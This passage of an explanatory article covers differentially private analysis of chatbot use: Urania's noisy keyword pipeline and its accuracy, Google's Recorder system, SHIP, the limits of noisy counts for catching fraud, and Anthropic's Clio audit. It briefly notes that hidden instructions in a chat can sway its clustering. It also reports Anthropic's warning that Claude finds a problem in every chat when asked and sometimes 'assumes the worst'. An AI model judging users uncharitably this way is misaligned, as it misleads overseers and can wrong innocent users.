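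2. The software adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small.
3. For a sample of conversations in each cluster, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The software counts the keywords, adds noise to every count and keeps the most frequent ones.
4. A model writes the summary from these keywords alone.

Suppose the true counts in a cluster are 140 for "refund", 95 for "bank", 60 for "charity" and 1 for "surgery". One conversation can change five counts, so the noise must be five times as large as for a single count. With ε = 1 for this step, the noise has a standard deviation of about 7. The noisy counts might be 133, 101, 58 and 6. The top three keywords are the same whether or not the conversation about surgery is in the data.

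The keyword list needs protection too, because a rare surname on it would show that someone had mentioned that name. Liu and colleagues either take the list from public chats or include only words whose noisy count passes a threshold.

The total ε is the sum of the values for the clustering, the cluster sizes and the keyword counts, plus the value for the keyword list if it comes from private chats. Each conversation belongs to only one cluster, so counting keywords in thousands of clusters adds no more to ε than counting them in one. The model that writes the summaries receives only keywords chosen from noisy counts, so the guarantee covers every title and description in the report, just as it covers everything a privately trained model writes. Knop and Liu (2025) point out in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that the guarantee doesn't depend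 on a model's skill at removing private details. If a chat contains hidden instructions for the model, they can change that chat's own keywords and cluster, but the noise accounts for such changes.

### How much detail is lost

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on a public collection of chats. The total ε in the table includes 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list. The last column shows how often an AI judge preferred Urania's summary to the other system's.

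| ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Topics covered | Urania preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% | 64% |

Without noise, Urania covered 91% of the topics. The strictest setting, ε = 5, produced about 300 clusters instead of 3,700 and missed most topics, yet its guarantee is still fairly weak. An outsider's estimate of the chance that a particular conversation is in the data could rise from 1% to 60%.

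The judge's preference for Urania means little, because both systems' summaries scored below 1.4 on average on a scale of 1 to 5. Some of Urania's summaries were wrong. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the chat under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a simple detector could tell from the summaries if one sensitive medical chat was among 100 conversations. On their measure, random guessing scores 0.50, and the detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. Knop and Liu consider this evidence that Urania protects privacy significantly better, but with 200 runs such a score varies by about 0.04 by chance, so the test hardly separates the two systems and the case for Urania's privacy rests on the theorem.

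### Use in products

With more data, the results can be usefully detailed even at a small ε. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM...*, used Urania on 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's chatbot Gemini. They published about 800 clusters, with titles as specific as "Playful Baldness Transformations in Image Editing", at a total ε of at most 0.04.

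Such a small value is partly due to random sampling, which also reduces the privacy loss in private training. If an analysis with ε = 1.6 uses a secret random 1% of all conversations, the guarantee for any one conversation has an ε of about 0.04.

Urania's guarantee covers what Google publishes, but Google still holds the conversations. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe a stricter system for Recorder, a transcription app on Google's Pixel phones. If users have agreed to share data, their phones encrypt some transcripts before sending them. Only approved, published software can decrypt the transcripts, and only inside a chip that keeps its contents secret even from Google. A small model sorts them by topic, and Google receives only noisy totals, with ε = 1 for each user in the published example. According to the technical paper, *Toward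 provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025), outsiders can check this without Google's cooperation, though Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge that current chips have known weaknesses.

In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) start from the questions an analyst wants to ask. Their system sorts conversations into categories and releases an artificial table with roughly the same statistics as the real one. On a public set of chats, it answered factual questions correctly 12.7 percentage points more often than the best earlier method. The system drops categories found in the data if their counts are too low, so a language model suggests missing ones from general knowledge. A provider could use this approach to list "fake charity appeals" as a category before anyone tries to write them, though the noise would still hide a small count.

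### What noisy counts can and cannot show

Suppose a provider has a model check whether each user has written fake charity appeals, counts each user at most once, and adds noise for differential privacy with ε = 0.5 before publishing the total. The noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8. If 500 users wrote such appeals, the published number will almost certainly be between 485 and 515. If five did, it could easily be 2 or 9. If nobody did, it would still be 5 or more about one time in 20.

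For large groups, the model's mistakes matter more than the added noise. If the model wrongly flags 0.1% of a million honest users, it adds about 1,000 to the count, with a standard deviation of about 32 between samples. Five real offenders couldn't be detected from that count even without added noise. But a provider that isn't bound by differential privacy can open the flagged conversations and look for the five.

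No design can keep the differential privacy guarantee and also name offenders. Suppose a report with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0 names a fraudster's account with probability 90%. Removing the account's data can lower this probability by at most a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, and adding innocent data in its place can lower it by at most the same factor again. The report would therefore still name the account with probability at least 33% if its owner had done nothing wrong.

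Lagzdin and Ramage count it as an advantage of Recorder's system that the statistics wouldn't reveal the answer even if a developer asked a question designed to single out one user. Differential privacy protects offenders in the same way. A provider can use it to measure a kind of misuse, but needs a separate process to find the accounts involved, with rules about who may open conversations and why. A noisy count can start that process. If fake charity appeals rise from about 20 to 500 in a week, investigators know what to look for. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover what investigators do next, including any bans.

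### One offender with many accounts

The result also depends on what the provider counts. In each row of this table, people hold 1,000 fraudulent conversations:

| | Counting conversations | Counting accounts | Counting people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with one account | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| One person with 500 accounts | 1,000 | 500 | 1 |
| 500 people with one account each | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

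With noise of about 2.8, a count of 500 or 1,000 stands out and a count of 1 does not. Urania protects single conversations, so it could reveal all three cases. But protecting only single conversations also weakens the protection of honest users. At ε = 5 per conversation, someone who has ten chats about an illness has a guarantee of only ε = 50 for all ten. Liu and colleagues leave protection for each user's whole history to future work.

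Protecting whole accounts is better for honest users and still exposes large networks, because ε = 0.5 per account adds up to ε = 250 for 500 accounts, which offers no meaningful protection. However, it hides a person who commits a thousand frauds from one account. Protecting each person instead would also hide someone who operates 500 accounts, and the provider would need to know which accounts belong together, for instance from credentials that limit the number of accounts per person. A provider that knows this has already done much of the investigation. Counting accounts therefore seems the best compromise for finding networks, although the count alone can't show whether 500 accounts belong to 500 people or to one.

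### A theorem or more detail

In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR had run their own studies with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Each study used about 250,000 conversations. When such studies find misuse, Anthropic passes the aggregated results to its Safeguards team.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) argues for keeping the rules because sharing no data would leave people unable to see how AI is changing the world, and hiding broad patterns would seriously damage the research. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the published clusters, and they couldn't. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

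Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit assumed too weak an adversary. Anthropic thinks interfering with a study would be far too difficult for what an attacker would gain, partly because outsiders don't know in advance which period the study will cover. That may be true today, but it relies on a judgment about attackers' effort that a theorem would make unnecessary.

Exact figures can also reveal more than intended. In an example from Anthropic, a report states that users' frustration was low in 70% of a cluster's 100 conversations and medium in 29%, so readers can infer that it was high in the one remaining conversation. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a harm unless it helps to identify someone. Adding noise to the figures would remove the certainty and limit what people can learn by combining several reports.

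Neither approach prevents the model from misjudging conversations. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every chat, it will find one, however minor. Anthropic also warns that Claude's cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". These errors are hard to catch when nobody reads the chats, so a provider shouldn't punish anyone based on a cluster alone, and Anthropic doesn't do so automatically.

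For reports that leave the company, differential privacy's formal guarantee seems worth the lost accuracy, since nobody can take back a published leak and large patterns remain visible despite the added noise. Investigators looking for a ring of five accounts need the details that the noise would hide, so their work has to rely on access controls and outside audits instead.
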